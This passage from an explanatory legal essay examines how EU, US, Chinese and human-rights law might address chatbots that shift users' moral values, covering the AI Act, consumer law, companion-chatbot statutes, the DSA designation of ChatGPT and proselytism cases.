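The law is most likely to cover changes in children's values. The Commission warns that systems designed to keep children dependent could shape their values and beliefs, and it recommends particular caution where the effects are uncertain. A ten-year-old who became emotionally attached to a chatbot and adopted its moral views might therefore have a case. But the law would still require that significant harm be likely. The Commission's examples of such harm include anxiety, self-harm and stunted social development, so a healthy, happy child would not qualify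 just because her views differed from her parents'.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Enforcement of the AI Act has only just begun in earnest. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor share the work. Since August 2, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are AI, which the users in the imagined country already know.

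The first big test of the Act arose from incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and does not concern anyone's values. No regulator appears to have fined a company for manipulation under Article 5 so far.

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). These harms are much easier to identify than a gradual change in what people value.

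### Consumer law and the limits of regulating speech

European consumer law has a lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise take. The European Commission notes that she need not suffer significant harm, and that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way. The Commission has long interpreted "transactional decision" to include continuing to use an online service. The directive might therefore cover flattery that keeps a woman talking to a chatbot, but it would not cover the flattery's effect on her view of assisted dying.

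On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that economic behaviour is still the concern. But the proposal's definition of vulnerability includes people whose misfortune is grave enough to impair their judgment, so it could well protect a woman whose father is dying. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

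The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial practices. Under its 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices about a product. Suppose a company advertised its chatbot as neutral on moral questions when its own tests had shown that the chatbot favored some moral views over others. The FTC could probably act, because some people would choose the chatbot for its neutrality. But it would be punishing the false advertisement, so the company could stop claiming neutrality and leave the chatbot unchanged.

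The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It has traditionally not treated emotional or other subjective harm as substantial in ordinary cases. A moral view that someone is content to hold would be even harder to count as a substantial injury.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution would make a broader law difficult. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that a state can't interfere with private speech merely to create what it considers a better balance of opinion. A law requiring chatbots to give both sides of the debate on assisted dying could fail for the same reason. But companies would have to show that a chatbot's answers are protected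 speech, which courts have not settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech.

Disclosure rules have a better chance, because the Supreme Court lets governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. A notice that users are talking to an AI easily meets that description, but a notice that the chatbot leans towards patients' wishes might not, because the company could dispute how the government measured the lean.

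### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have gone further for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take a break at least every three hours. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that people can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator. New York and Connecticut have also passed laws on companion chatbots. Italy fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million, but it did so under data protection law.

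These laws respond to dependence and self-harm. They could also limit moral influence indirectly, since people may find it harder to dismiss the opinions of a companion they rely on. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so some general chatbots might qualify. But a company could follow every rule and still give all its users the same moral slant.

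China also regulates the values themselves. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality. The draft barred companies from manipulating users' emotions or leading them into unreasonable decisions, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours. It also required them to train these systems on data that reflected the official values. Rules like these can protect citizens from companies' influence over their values while increasing the government's influence over those values.

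### Laws that look at society as a whole

The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to diffuse influence because it applies without anyone having to identify an individual victim first. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights.

For years it was unclear whether the Act applied to chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations that come with the designation.

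Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. It depends on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but people also use the chatbot without searching the web. A woman who asks what she owes her dying father may get an answer that draws on no website. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one. If regulators accept this, OpenAI might have to consider whether ChatGPT's default answers affect public debate.

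The most useful obligation may be to share data. Approved researchers will be able to request it from OpenAI to study risks to society. If the data included records of ordinary conversations, with suitable privacy protection, researchers could check which considerations the chatbot puts first when it answers real users.

The AI Act has a similar duty for the most advanced general-purpose models. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks these models pose. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, for instance across a large population. The secret campaign would fit that description well, but an unplanned default might also fall outside this duty because it is hardly strategic.

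Both sets of duties require someone to decide which effects on society are negative, so they are less neutral than they look. If a chatbot's default answers raised support for assisted dying, one official might see a danger to public debate, and another might see people becoming more compassionate. A regulator could avoid that choice by treating any large shift in opinion caused by an undisclosed lean as a risk, whatever its direction.

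### Freedom of thought

Some human rights lawyers argue that international law already protects people from having their minds manipulated. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to hold or adopt a belief of their choice. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the same three freedoms. Under both treaties, a government may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but never the beliefs themselves.

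In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued that freedom of thought includes freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. If so, no public benefit could justify such an alteration. The lawyer Susie Alegre has similarly argued that the right should apply to digital technology designed to shape what people think.

The right to freedom of thought is attractive here because it does not depend on physical or financial harm. But courts have decided very few cases about thought as distinct from religion, so it is unclear which alterations the right forbids. The right is also absolute, so no justification can excuse a violation. If it covered every influence on thought, schools and advertisements would violate it. A court would therefore have to define the forbidden kind of influence narrowly, and would face the same disputes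 over manipulation that divide philosophers. The treaties also bind governments rather than companies, so a user would usually have to argue that her government had failed to protect her.

Two religious cases suggest how a court might proceed. Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, called on a woman in Crete in 1986 to discuss religion, and Greek courts convicted him of proselytism, or trying to convert her by improper means. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his freedom of religion. It accepted that a state may forbid improper methods, such as brainwashing or pressure on people in distress, but found that the Greek courts had not shown that he used any.

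Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, the court considered three air force officers who had tried to convert civilians and airmen under their command. It upheld their convictions for trying to convert the airmen, who could not easily walk away from a superior, but not for trying to convert the civilians. In both this case and the earlier one, the judges looked at how the speaker had tried to change someone's beliefs and how much power he had over that person, without asking whether the new religion was better than the old one. A chatbot user is closer to the civilians, since she can end the conversation, but neither case involved a speaker who was advising half the country.

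### Should the law reach changes in values?

The best reason to extend the law is to cover secret campaigns. Most people would want to forbid a company from secretly exploiting grief to change a country's moral views, but the AI Act may not forbid this unless someone suffers a separate harm. It seems strange to protect people from being manipulated into buying a bad insurance policy but not from being manipulated into changing their views on life and death.

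The best reason for caution is that officials would enforce the law. The Greek ban on proselytism was supposed to protect people from improper pressure, but the authorities used it against religious minorities. Democratic governments also have opinions about what chatbots should say. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology to avoid. That order applied only to models the government bought, but if officials had similar power over everyone's chatbots, successive administrations could enforce opposite definitions of bias.

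Companies threatened with fines might also make their chatbots refuse moral questions, which would leave the woman without help when she most needed it. Or they might keep answers close to current opinion, which could hold back legitimate change.

These dangers are greatest with a general ban on illegitimate value change, because a court would have to decide which of many ordinary influences were acceptable. They are much smaller with a ban on deliberate, covert campaigns that exploit people's weaknesses. The law could drop the requirement of significant harm for those campaigns, as European consumer law does for misleading sales practices. A prosecutor would have to prove the method and the intention, and it would not matter which moral view the company wanted to spread.

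The law should treat unplanned defaults more lightly, since nobody set out to manipulate anyone. Fining a company because public opinion changed would punish it for something nobody can reliably measure, and would encourage governments to protect the opinions they prefer. Requiring the company to test its defaults and give independent researchers access is much less dangerous. Officials could still abuse these powers, for example by investigating only the chatbots whose lean they disliked. Companies should therefore be able to challenge an investigation in court, where a judge could ask whether the regulator had treated chatbots with the opposite lean the same way.
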